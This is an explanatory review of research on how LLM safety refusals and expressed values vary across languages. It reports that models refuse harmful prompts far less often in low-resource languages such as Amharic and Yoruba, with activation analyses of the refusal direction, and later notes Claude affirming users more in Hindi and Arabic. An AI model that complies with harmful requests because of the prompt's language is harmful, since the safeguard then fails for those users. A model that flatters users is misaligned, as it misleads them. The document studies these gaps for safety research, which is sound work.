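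Some of these failures may be unusable text rather than compliance, as in Dahir's Somali test. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, counted garbled or irrelevant replies as non-refusals. Qwen failed to refuse 52.1% of harmful Amharic prompts even after the classifier had flagged them and the signal had increased. Native speakers who read Qwen's Amharic replies for *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* found severe script corruption. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) estimates that models with 3 to 14 billion parameters failed to produce a usable reply 8.2% of the time in English and 22.0% of the time in four lower-resource languages.

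People who checked 600 low-resource replies agreed with the judge on 92.5% of them. In 32 of the 45 disagreements, the judge had counted a reply as a refusal and the human had not, so the true refusal rates are probably a little lower than reported.

### How much of the English signal remains

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* seems to reach a bleaker conclusion. It covers Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, with harmful prompts that native speakers corrected after machine translation and then also rewrote to fit local culture. For each language, the researchers subtracted the average activations for safe prompts from those for harmful prompts. They then calculated how much of the English difference, *r*ₑₙ, was present in the other language's difference, *r*:

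retained share = (*r*ₑₙ · *r*) / (*r*ₑₙ · *r*ₑₙ) × 100%

A share of 100% means that harmful prompts move the activations as far along the English direction as they do in English. A share of 0% means no movement along it, and a negative share means movement in the opposite direction. The table gives the results for the direct translations.

| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
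| Mistral 7B | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

Only Swahili in Llama retained more than 10% of the English signal. The culturally adapted prompts gave similar results, with 27.7% for Swahili in Llama and less than 7% for every other pair of language and model.

The retained share can be low because the difference is shorter than in English or because it points in a different direction. The published figures imply that the differences were about 28% to 60% as long as the English ones, which explains only part of the loss. Most of the loss came from the change in direction, since the difference was nearly at right angles to the English one in most pairs.

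### Whether the two studies conflict

Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B in Swahili and Amharic.

| Model and language | Harmful prompts refused (Aziz and colleagues) | English signal retained (*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety*) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, Swahili | 38.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen, Swahili | 22.9% | −1.1% |
| Llama, Amharic | 9.8% | −7.4% |
| Qwen, Amharic | 4.4% | −1.2% |

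The pair that retained the most signal also had the highest refusal rate, though four pairs are too few to establish a relationship. Both studies found a weaker signal in these languages, but they differ on whether the models still detect the harm.

Much of the apparent disagreement between the studies comes from what they measured. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while the retained share depends on their size. Suppose harmful prompts score 10 on average in English and 1 in Amharic, and harmless prompts average 0 in both. Amharic retains only 10% of the signal. But if Amharic scores vary by only about 0.2 within each group, almost every harmful prompt still scores higher than almost every harmless one, and the AUC is close to 1.

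That explanation doesn't account for the negative shares. If the two studies had used the same direction, layer and prompts, a negative share would mean that harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones, which would normally put the AUC below 0.5. But the studies took their directions from different languages (English alone in one, ten languages together in the other) and different layers (for Llama, layer 10 in Aziz and colleagues' study and layer 16 in the other).

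The choice of safe prompts probably matters more. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* took its safe prompts from several unrelated datasets, including a collection of parallel English and Twi text, so its comparisons mix harmfulness with differences in topic and style that vary by language. Aziz and colleagues avoided that problem by translating the same English prompts into every language. But their harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, so their direction may partly reflect a difference in style that survives translation, which would make harmfulness look easier to decode than it is.

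*Minionese* reduces both problems by pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one of the same structure and length. In Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, classifiers trained on the models' activations distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of at least 0.85, although the models often complied with the harmful ones. In Yoruba and Zulu, the AUC fell close to chance in the late layers. The activations may therefore represent harm too weakly to trigger a refusal in moderately covered languages, and may not represent it at all in the least covered ones.

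All of these results come from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and newer models have surpassed them. Outside researchers cannot access the activations of commercial models, so it is unclear how far the findings apply to those models.

### An illustration with a threshold

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model's probability of refusing a harmful prompt depends on how far the signal exceeds a threshold:

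P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + e^−(signal − threshold))

| Coverage in the safety data | Signal minus threshold | Probability of refusal | Response entropy | Chance that two answers conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 4 | 0.98 | 0.13 bits | 4% |
| Middling | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.96 bits | 47% |
| Very thin | −2.5 | 0.08 | 0.39 bits | 14% |

As the refusal signal weakens, the probability of refusal falls steadily. Entropy rises until the signal equals the threshold, then falls. With moderate coverage, the model therefore refuses less often and less consistently. With very thin coverage, it becomes more consistent again because it nearly always complies.

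The refusal score in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a measurable counterpart to the margin in this formula. It is based on the first word or word piece of a reply, and equals the logarithm of the probability that this is a typical refusal word, minus the logarithm of the probability that it is anything else. Using this score as the margin in the formula gives the probability that the reply opens with a refusal word.

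They also found that the harmful prompts that models answered had activations between those of refused prompts and harmless ones. Similarly, Aziz and colleagues found that the harmful prompts their model still didn't refuse were closer to the classifier's boundary than those the classifier helped it refuse. Repeated answers to prompts near a boundary should conflict, but neither study sampled repeated answers.

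### Why it matters how the signal weakens

A signal can weaken by the same amount for every prompt or by the same proportion. As a second invented example, suppose the threshold is 4 and, in English, the more blatant half of the harmful prompts have a signal of 10 and the rest have a signal of 6.

| Case | Signals | Refusal rate | Chance that two answers conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10 and 6 | 94% | 11% |
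| Every signal falls by 4 | 6 and 2 | 50% | 21% |
| Every signal halves | 5 and 3 | 50% | 39% |

The refusal rate is 50% whether every signal falls by 4 or halves, but conflicting answers are almost twice as common when the signals halve, and kappa is 0.21 rather than 0.58. Since the refusal rates are equal, the shifted average cannot explain this difference. Halving the signals also halves the gap between blatant and less blatant prompts, so both kinds end up close to the threshold.

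The results of Aziz and colleagues lean toward a proportional loss, because harmful and harmless prompts became harder to tell apart instead of all moving down together. Signals also shrank on unfamiliar inputs in Kang, Setlur and colleagues' small networks. But a smaller gap between harmful and harmless prompts does not prove that the differences among harmful prompts, which kappa depends on, shrink too.

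### Where instability should peak

If refusal works like this, a model should be least predictable where its refusal rate is near one half, whatever the language's tier. In Aziz and colleagues' results, the language closest to that point was Yoruba for Qwen (43.5%), Burmese for Gemma (54.9%) and Korean for Llama (50.5%). Llama might therefore be less predictable in Korean, a medium-tier language, than in Amharic, where it refused only 9.8% of harmful prompts.

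But the Korean figure depends heavily on the judge. When Aziz and colleagues relabeled the same replies with another judge, PolyGuard, the refusal rate rose by 45.1 percentage points, to 95.6%. A third judge put it at 57.5%. Wang and colleagues used a fourth judge and found a refusal rate of about 71% for the same model in Korean. The fall between the high and low tiers is more robust, because the third judge's low-tier averages, which covered four of the six languages, were within four percentage points of the original judge's.

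*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) reports rates for a somewhat larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. The table's resource classes come from the 2020 taxonomy, in which 5 is the highest. The last column gives *P*(1 − *P*), the largest possible average within-prompt variance at each rate.

| Language | Resource class | Harmful prompts without a refusal | Largest possible within-prompt variance |
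|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 4.9% | 0.05 |
| Belarusian | 3 | 24.7% | 0.19 |
| Yoruba | 2 | 61.5% | 0.24 |
| Bashkir | 1 | 87.9% | 0.11 |
| Tajik | 1 | 92.0% | 0.07 |

The last column rises and falls as the threshold example predicts, with its peak at Yoruba. But it shows only the maximum rate at which two answers to the same prompt could conflict, on average. The actual rate in Yoruba could be zero, since Qwen might refuse the same 38.5% of prompts every time. The maximum is about 15% in Tajik, compared with 47% in Yoruba.

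Ivanova counts every non-refusal as compliance, so incoherent replies may inflate compliance rates for the least-covered languages. The Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik translations may also be unreliable, because Ivanova checked them using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi rather than native command of the target languages.

*Minionese* found a sharp drop in refusals between its second and third tiers and interpreted it as a threshold effect. But the test ran with the randomness off, which can make a gradual change look abrupt. If the margin in the formula falls from 0.5 to −0.5, the probability of refusal falls only from 62% to 38%, but without randomness the model switches from always refusing to never refusing.

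The higher entropy that Zhang, Patel and colleagues measured in low-resource languages would fit the rising part of the curve. Their test included no language in which the models as a group almost never refused, so it could not show whether entropy falls again there. Sampling Qwen2.5-14B repeatedly in Ivanova's five languages would test this directly. The threshold account predicts more conflicting answers in Yoruba than in either English or Tajik.

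## How repeatable value-survey answers are

Aligned behavior includes the values a model expresses as well as its refusals. Researchers usually measure these values with questionnaires written for people. The best known is the World Values Survey, whose interviewers have asked people around the world about family, religion, work and politics since 1981. Most studies compare a model's answers with those of people in a particular country to see how well the model fits that culture. This is separate from measuring whether the model answers consistently. If a model answers 1 half the time and 9 the other half, its average of 5 may match a country's average even though no single answer is close to it.

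### How researchers give a survey to a model

*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) asked ten models 63 questions in 11 languages. The questions came from the World Values Survey and a similar questionnaire by the psychologist Geert Hofstede. One prompt asks how important moderation is on a scale from 1 to 5, and tells the model to reply only with "my answer is X". The researchers asked each question in a new conversation so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. They sent each prompt ten times at temperature 1 and twice at temperature 0.

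Many studies do not repeat their questions. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) lists 25 earlier studies. Ten took a single answer to each question, and five read the model's probabilities for the options instead of sampling answers. Only eight sampled several answers per question, between 5 and 100.

A single answer can be very misleading. Libovický scaled all answers from 0 to 1 and measured the average squared difference between a model's answers and a country's averages. For a small Mistral model that wrote out its reasoning first, the distance from the United States was 0.022 with sampled answers, similar to the distance between two Western countries. With randomness turned off, it was 0.188, almost three times the distance between Germany and Iran (0.069). Libovický recommends taking dozens of samples.

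Translation is less of a problem for self-consistency than for comparisons between languages. The World Values Survey asks whether casual sex is justifiable, but *LLMs and Cultural Values* points out that the official German version specifies frequently changing partners and the Arabic version refers to sex outside marriage. A model may answer differently in Arabic because the question is different. This difference in wording does not affect whether the model answers the Arabic version the same way each time, although a vague translation could make its answers more variable.

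### Self-consistency in four languages

*Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) found that models' answers were less self-consistent than resampled human survey data, particularly outside English. The study tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and three OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese.

Each prompt told the model to imagine a researcher interviewing ten representative citizens about a topic, such as divorce or the death penalty, and to summarize the interviews rather than give its own opinion. The prompts named no country, so the language was the only clue to the culture. GPT-3.5 Turbo then labeled each imagined citizen as for, against or neither, and the balance of "for" and "against" became the model's score for that topic.

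Rystrøm and colleagues combined 35 topics, five wordings of each topic and ten versions of the instructions into 1,750 possible prompts, then drew 300 for each model and language. Between 111 and 299 of each 300 replies were usable, because some were in the wrong language or did not contain the interviews.

Self-consistency here is the correlation between a model's topic scores in repeated replies, where 1 means perfect consistency and 0 means the scores are random. Because the repeated replies came from differently worded prompts, the measure combines sampling variance with rewording variance. Resampled human survey answers had correlations of 0.66 to 0.84, depending on the country, and the models scored lower, even in English.

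The human range looks low for a large survey, probably because the figures come from small resamples. Suppose that average support over all topics is 50%, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points between topics. Scores from two random groups of ten people per topic would then correlate at only about 0.77, while scores from groups of 1,000 would correlate at above 0.99. Small resamples would make the human figures a reasonable benchmark for ten imagined interviews. But the people all answered the same wording of each question, while the models received different wordings, so some of the models' shortfall probably comes from the changes in wording.

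The lower values outside English could have causes other than erratic answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo may have made more labeling errors in Danish than in English. A shifted center could also lower the correlation. If a model's Danish scores were closer to 50%, with a standard deviation of 15 points between topics instead of 25, the correlation for groups of ten would fall from 0.77 to 0.50, even if the model drew its imagined citizens as reliably as before. Like kappa, self-consistency measured this way depends on how much scores differ between topics.

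### Self-consistency and cultural fit

Rystrøm and colleagues also examined what predicts a model's cultural fit, which they measured as the rank correlation between its topic scores and those of a human population. Self-consistency was a strong predictor, with a regression coefficient of 0.62. Language ability, measured by standard tests in each language, predicted fit less reliably. Better language ability was associated with better fit in all four languages for the Gemma models, but only in English for the OpenAI models. For the OpenAI models in Dutch, it was associated with worse fit.

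In the Portuguese results, for example, self-consistency rose and fell roughly along with how well the models matched Portuguese speakers' views. GPT-4 Turbo matched those views much better than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but its successor, GPT-4o, fell back to about the level of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Part of this link is arithmetic, because random noise in a set of scores lowers their correlation with anything else. If the human averages are exact, then

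observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

where reliability is the correlation between two repeated measurements. Suppose a model's long-run average scores have a correlation of 0.5 with those of a population. The observed correlation would be 0.45 at a reliability of 0.8 and only 0.27 at a reliability of 0.3. The model would seem to fit the culture worse although its average views were the same. Rystrøm and colleagues raise a similar concern, that an apparent gain in cultural fit may only reflect less variable answers. Their result therefore doesn't show that a more consistent model holds views closer to those of its users.

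The study also provides little evidence about underrepresented languages, because Danish, Dutch and Portuguese all have far more text online than most of the world's languages. Developers have since replaced all six models.

### A test with newer models

*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) found no general loss of self-consistency outside English. Five models answered the Political Compass four times each in English, Spanish and French, at a temperature of 0.5. The questionnaire has 62 statements and gives one score for economic views and another for social views.

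To test rewording, the researchers had software translate the statements into German and back. They then correlated a model's average answers to the original statements with its average answers to the reworded ones.

| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
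| Mistral Large | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| All models together | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

GPT-4o was slightly less consistent in Spanish and French than in English, which fits the earlier finding, but GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large were slightly more consistent. GPT-3.5 was the least consistent model in every language. The differences between languages are more informative than the levels, which are not comparable with those of Rystrøm and colleagues because these correlations use averages of four direct answers instead of single sets of imagined interviews. The rewording left nine statements unchanged in English, five in Spanish and three in French, so any effect should have favored English.

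A model's overall score can change even when its answers to the two versions of a questionnaire are highly correlated, because the correlation can remain high if most answers move in the same direction. In English, the reworded questionnaire moved the economic scores of four models to the right by 0.9 to 2.5 points on a scale from −10 to 10.

The four repeated runs also give a rough measure of sampling variance. The variance of GPT-3.5's economic score was 0.08 in English, 0.49 in Spanish and 0.76 in French. A shift in the average score may explain some of this increase, because the French score was close to the middle of the scale, where answers have more room to vary. But GPT-3.5's social score also moved to the middle of the scale in French, and its variance fell from 0.23 to 0.01.

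For the other four models, the variance of the economic score averaged 0.21 in English, 0.05 in Spanish and 0.07 in French. Qwen-2.5 accounted for more than half of the English figure, and four runs are too few to estimate variance precisely. Still, there is no sign that these models were more erratic in Spanish or French than in English. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (Zhong, Yun and Sun, 2024) also found that earlier models were relatively consistent within a single language, although their answers could differ between languages.

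### Comparing noise with differences between models

Even in English, the noise in survey answers can be as large as the differences that researchers want to measure. Nguyen and Ahmad gave 12 models ten questions that social scientists use to place countries on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. One axis of this map runs from concern with survival to self-expression, and the other from traditional to secular values. For each model and question, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

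NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

| Term | Standard deviation of |
|---|---|
| σ_seed | One model's answers to the same prompt with ten random seeds |
| σ_prompt | One model's answers under 30 versions of the instructions |
| σ_culture | The average answers of the different models to that question |

The 30 versions combined three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as an average human being or a typical person. The survey question stayed the same, so σ_prompt measures sensitivity to the surrounding instructions.

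The median ratio was 0.87. The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of the 117 valid model-question pairs (42%) and exceeded 2 for 14 of them. The highest, 5.56, came from AceGPT-7B, a model built for Arabic speakers, on whether abortion is justifiable. When the ratio is above 1, a researcher who asks the question once cannot reliably tell whether a model's answer differs from the average model's.

The threshold is strict because the formula adds the two standard deviations, σ_seed and σ_prompt. Independent sources of noise partly cancel, so their combined standard deviation is the square root of the sum of their variances. If σ_seed is 0.6, σ_prompt is 0.8 and σ_culture is 1.2, the published formula gives a ratio of 1.17, while the square-root formula gives 0.83. Nguyen and Ahmad chose the sum as an upper bound. But they could not fully measure sampling noise in the commercial models, so the ratios for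 those models may be too low.

The ratio's denominator measures how much the tested models differ from each other, not how much people in different countries differ. If all the models give nearly the same answer to a question, even a little noise produces a high ratio.

A ratio can be low because answers are at the end of the scale. Four models, including GPT-4o, always rated homosexuality 10 out of 10 for justifiability, so their answers did not vary. The median ratio for that question was only 0.57, even though Claude Sonnet 4.6 often changed its answer when the instructions changed.

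GPT-4o had a median ratio of 1.14, while GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model from the same family, had a median ratio of zero under the same procedure. Larger models are therefore not always steadier. Sensitivity to tone also varied: changing only the tone moved Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11 units on the cultural map but moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.41 units, which is comparable to the distance between some countries.

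Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 versions of the instructions, and AceGPT-7B always refused the question on national pride. Counting these refusals as answers with zero variance would make the models appear perfectly reliable on questions they refused to answer. Nguyen and Ahmad left out these three model-question pairs. Comparisons between languages would also need to separate refusals from answers, because a model might refuse more survey questions in one language than in another.

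Every prompt in the study was in English, even for models built for Chinese or Arabic speakers, so the results show that survey answers are often noisy but not whether they are noisier in Arabic or Chinese. A comparison between languages could use the same formula but should keep σ_culture fixed. Otherwise the ratio could be higher in Arabic just because the models' answers were more alike in that language.

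### Changes of format

Answers can also change when the researcher alters only the format of a question. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 opinion questions with four possible answers each. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for an option's text instead of its number, often shifted answers by more than the standard deviation between the average answers of 15 countries. That standard deviation was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a third of a point on the original four-point scale.

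Khan and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and averaged three runs, so these shifts reflect each model's response to the format rather than sampling variance, despite what the paper's title suggests. For example, a model could consistently give one answer when the options are in ascending order and another when the order is reversed.

One test measured preferences indirectly, by asking models to judge pairs of job application letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values. Requiring the models to explain their reasoning sharply changed their preferences between long-term and short-term orientation, but hardly changed their preferences on power distance, the acceptance of unequal power. Format effects therefore depend on the value being tested, so a test of one value may not reveal a format effect on another.

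The answer options can also produce a steady preference. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the value of human lives from 11 countries. When they included a neutral option, the model chose it in every comparison. When they removed that option, the model's answers ranked some countries above others. A researcher who never offered a neutral option could find the same ranking on every repeat and mistake it for a settled value.

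Two further tests are less relevant to repeatability. One examined whether a model's position on a few cultural values predicts its position on the rest (extrapolation). Khan and colleagues had the models answer as people from 65 countries, then grouped the countries by their scores on Hofstede's six dimensions. Groupings based on only a few dimensions agreed with the full grouping little better than chance. The same was true of real survey data, so this weakness is not specific to models.

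In the other test, steering, the researchers told models to answer as people from 15 particular countries. The average distance between a model's answers and human answers was 6.14 times the average distance between the countries' own answers. With automatically optimized prompts, the ratio was still 1.94. Khan and colleagues call the steered answers erratic, but a model that gave the same unrepresentative answers every time would also score badly, because the measure mainly reflects how far answers are from human ones rather than their consistency.

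### Repeatable answers without certainty

A model can give nearly identical output every time and still be uncertain which answer to choose. JEV, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026, makes this visible because it returns a probability for each of a question's fixed options instead of generating text. In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) gave it the 24 questions of Hofstede's survey in English and Arabic. They asked it to answer as 12 described Saudis and 12 matching Americans, and with no person described. They sent each of the 1,200 resulting prompts 30 times in each of eight request formats, for 288,000 answers.

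From the probabilities, they calculated an expected answer for every reply:

E = 1 × *p*₁ + 2 × *p*₂ + 3 × *p*₃ + 4 × *p*₄ + 5 × *p*₅

In the main request format, 99.7% of the variance in expected answers was between prompts rather than between repeats of the same prompt. This share, the intraclass correlation (0.997), plays the same role here as kappa does for refusals. The standard deviation across the 30 repeats averaged only 0.03 on the five-point scale.

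These figures combine English and Arabic, but the Arabic answers cannot have been much less repeatable than the English ones. Half of the prompts were in Arabic, so even if the English answers had never varied, the standard deviation in Arabic would have averaged only about 0.06.

JEV was nevertheless less confident in Arabic. Its confidence value, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is based on the shape of its probability distribution, averaged 0.53 in English and 0.44 in Arabic. Confidence was lower in Arabic for all 25 ways of describing the respondent, including no description, and for 20 of the 24 questions. For the question about having a boss one can respect, it was 0.59 in English and 0.35 in Arabic.

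The difference between repeatability and certainty matters because a chat assistant normally picks one answer at random according to its probabilities. The table shows two invented distributions of answers to a survey question.

| Language | Probabilities of answers 1 to 5 | Expected answer | Chance that two sampled answers agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5%, 10%, 70%, 10%, 5% | 3 | 52% |
| Arabic | 10%, 20%, 40%, 20%, 10% | 3 | 26% |

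If a model returned these exact probabilities every time, its expected answer would be perfectly repeatable in both languages. But if it sampled one answer from them each time, two answers would agree half as often in Arabic. JEV's lower confidence is therefore more comparable to sampling variance in a chat assistant than JEV's near-perfect repeatability is. The theory of a mixed default also predicts a steady but flatter distribution for unfamiliar inputs.

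The result is weak evidence for that theory, though. Confidence was lower in Arabic in seven of the eight request formats, but Asseri and Asseri could rule out a zero difference in only three. In one format they mixed the languages, and confidence was slightly higher for Arabic questions with English instructions than for English questions with Arabic instructions, so confidence seemed to depend more on the language of the instructions than on that of the questions. TypeSafe trained JEV mainly on English, but how much Arabic the training data included is unknown. Low confidence is also not necessarily a fault on a value question, which has no correct answer.

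### The gap in low-resource languages

Few value surveys have tested self-consistency in low-resource languages. Some repeat their questions but use only English, and others include low-resource languages but don't measure self-consistency.

| Study | Languages | Repeated answers | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) | English only | 20 per question | Fit with the values of Europeans |
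| *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) | Six, including Swahili and Hindi | 10 per question | Quality of the answers |
| *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) | Many, including Amharic, Hausa, Shona and Burmese | Not its focus | Fit with human survey answers |

*Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* comes closest to a suitable test, because it sampled ten answers at temperature 1. The answers in Swahili, Hindi and Hebrew were consistently worse than those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. The lower average scores indicate a shift but don't establish less stability, since the answers could be equally poor every time.

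*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) found that Llama 2's answers were less consistent across languages than other models' answers, which is unsurprising since Meta did not intend Llama 2 for languages other than English. This result does not show whether answers repeat within one language.

Researchers could fill this gap without writing a new questionnaire. The latest World Values Survey has official translations in more than 50 languages, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025). Researchers would need to ask a model each question dozens of times in English and in a language such as Hausa, using several wordings checked by native speakers. They could then divide the variance of the repeated answers by the largest variance possible at their mean, which would help distinguish a wider spread from a shifted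 average.

The public dataset from *LLMs and Cultural Values* contains 332,640 answers, including some in Hindi and Farsi. For each prompt, it has two sets of five answers at temperature 1, one with a standard system prompt and one without. Comparing the answers within each set would give a first estimate of sampling variance for every language. Five answers give only a rough estimate for a single question, but averaging over the 63 questions and ten models would make the estimate much more precise.

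## Steady differences between languages

A difference between languages is unlikely to be noise if it recurs over thousands of conversations or appears in models from several companies. Researchers have found many such differences, mostly in the values that models express. These differences are the best evidence that alignment has shifted.

### Claude's values in 20 languages

The largest study, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026), sampled 309,815 real Claude.ai conversations in which the user gave Claude a subjective task, such as advising on a conflict with a friend. It drew equally from three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the site's 20 most common languages, with about 5,000 conversations for each pairing of model and language.

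An earlier Anthropic study had identified 3,307 values in Claude's replies. The researchers grouped these into 339 broader values and had Claude label each one as present or absent in every conversation. They then compressed the labels into four axes using dimensionality reduction, which finds values that tend to appear together.

| Axis | Values at one end | Values at the other end | Languages that leaned each way |
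|---|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. caution | Accommodation, respect for preferences | Harm reduction, responsible guidance | Arabic (deference), English (caution) |
| Warmth vs. rigor | Encouragement, positive framing | Accuracy, transparency | Hindi and Arabic (warmth), English and Russian (rigor) |
| Depth vs. brevity | Nuance, critical thinking | Brevity, compliance | English (depth), Arabic (brevity) |
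| Candor vs. execution | Honesty, intellectual humility | Results orientation, optimization | Dutch (candor), Indonesian (execution) |

Claude's responses differed most between languages on warmth versus rigor and on candor versus execution. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude used more polite language and humor and more often affirmed the user's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Anthropic points out that two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, may form different impressions of its quality.

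Speakers of different languages may also bring different requests to Claude, so the researchers controlled statistically for each conversation's task, its topic and the values the user expressed. These controls may miss subtler differences in how people write, and Anthropic says it still wants to study the influence of tone and style.

The labels could introduce bias. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study, assigned them. It might, for example, count the ordinary courtesies of Hindi as warmth. Anthropic tested the labeling on 800 conversations translated into eight languages but did not rule out some remaining bias. *Beyond Surface Cues* (Shrestha, 2026) examined outputs from 12 models in English, French and Chinese, and found that the source language became much harder to identify after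 translation, and harder again once names were hidden. A rater who sees the original language and names may mistake these cues for cultural differences.

The four axes also capture only about 15% of the variation that remained after the controls, so languages may differ in many ways the axes leave out.

Anthropic does not know what causes the differences, but it suggests two explanations, neither of which it has tested. Training Claude to express consistent values may work better in languages with abundant data, and Claude may learn different values from languages whose data contains a lot of professional writing. Even if the first explanation is correct, it would not show whether Claude settles on other values in languages with little data or expresses different ones from reply to reply.

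### What averages over conversations leave out

An average over thousands of conversations can be precise enough to reveal small differences, even if individual replies vary widely. In Anthropic's figures for the three models, Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 standard deviations toward caution on the axis from deference to caution, and Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.14 toward deference. One standard deviation is the typical spread across all conversations. If positions follow a normal curve with about that spread for each model, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation only about 61% of the time.

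Each language has about 15,000 conversations, so the standard error of its average is only about 0.008 standard deviations. Researchers can detect a tendency too small for any single user to notice. But they can't infer from a precise average for Hindi that Claude would give a Hindi speaker the same answer twice.

Suppose Hindi replies are 0.2 standard deviations warmer than the overall average. The table gives three invented ways in which this could happen.

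| Change in Hindi | Average shift | Added variance across conversations | Effect on a repeated request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reply is 0.2 warmer | 0.2 | 0 | No added inconsistency |
| One request in ten always gets a reply that is 2 warmer | 0.2 | 0.36 | No added inconsistency |
| Every reply has a one-in-ten chance of being 2 warmer | 0.2 | 0.36 | More conflicting replies |

The averages cannot distinguish any of these cases, and even the spread across Hindi conversations could not separate the last two. To separate those, Anthropic would have to generate several replies to each request in both Hindi and English, then compare how much the replies to the same request vary in each language.

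The sample also says little about the languages with the least data, which are unlikely to be among the 20 most common on Claude.ai.

### Patterns that several models share

If models' behavior is random, separately built models should not follow the same pattern. In *Clash of Languages*, Wang (2026) had 11 models from five countries write roughly 74,000 passages on 14 social and political topics in 16 languages. Some passages argued for a position, some argued against it, and some were meant to be neutral. Wang measured where the neutral passages fell between the two sides.

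Prompt language explained about five times as much of the systematic variance in this neutral point as model choice did. The models also shifted in similar ways. Each model's pattern across languages and topics correlated with the average of the other ten models, with a mean correlation of 0.61, which independent noise in each model could not produce.

That correlation leaves more than 60% of the variance in a typical model's pattern unexplained, and some of that may be noise. Part of the agreement might come from the scoring method, if it treats some languages differently regardless of which model wrote the text. The fivefold ratio compares two sources of shifts in averages, so it does not measure how much a model's passages vary when it receives the same prompt again.

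*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) found a shift in Hindi with everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or writing help. The study tested 21 models in English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. A GPT-4o judge placed each reply on the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map.

In English, all 21 models leaned toward secular and self-expression values. They leaned less strongly that way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some moved toward traditional and survival values in Hindi. The judge correctly scored 80% to 91% of replies with known labels, depending on the language and axis, so scoring errors may account for a little of the differences between languages.

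The researchers repeated the whole evaluation 20 times for each model, but each repeat produced an average over many prompts. A model's average can therefore look steady while its individual replies conflict. If every reply's score were a coin toss between 0 and 1, a single score would have a standard deviation of 0.5, but the average of 20 scores would have a standard deviation of only 0.11.

Another of their tests comes closer to measuring repeatability. They drew sets of four replies to the same prompt at temperature 1 and checked which values appeared. On average, only 15% of the sets contained a traditional reply and 30% contained a survival reply, so the models' usual values persisted in most draws. Repeating this test in Hindi would show whether the models that shifted in that language consistently favor traditional replies or alternate between traditional and secular ones.

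The size of a language's effect also depends on what other information the model has about the user. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) scored replies from three models for individualism. The table shows the change in standard deviations compared with an English prompt that names no country. Negative numbers mean a move toward collectivism.

| Model | Effect of using the native language | Effect of naming the country in English |
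|---|---|---|
| Gemini | −0.75 | −1.21 |
| Claude | −0.39 | −0.55 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.32 | −0.61 |

Switching to the native language and naming the country both moved all three models in the same direction, and naming the country had the larger effect. But when the prompt already named the country, switching to the native language made Claude slightly more collectivist and Gemini more individualist. Part of the apparent effect of language may therefore come from the model inferring where the user lives.

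### Twenty refusals in Hindi

A small experiment gives the clearest example of a shift without visible instability. The 2026 forum post *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?* reports tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The models scored sensitive topics from 0 to 100 by how important and positive each topic is for society. Each model answered 20 times in each of four languages.

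Sonnet 4.6 refused all 20 times in Hindi. In the other languages, it answered and gave nearly every topic a score of about 60 to 70. No other combination of model and language produced such refusals. The model's decision to answer or refuse therefore differed between Hindi and the other languages, but did not vary across the Hindi samples.

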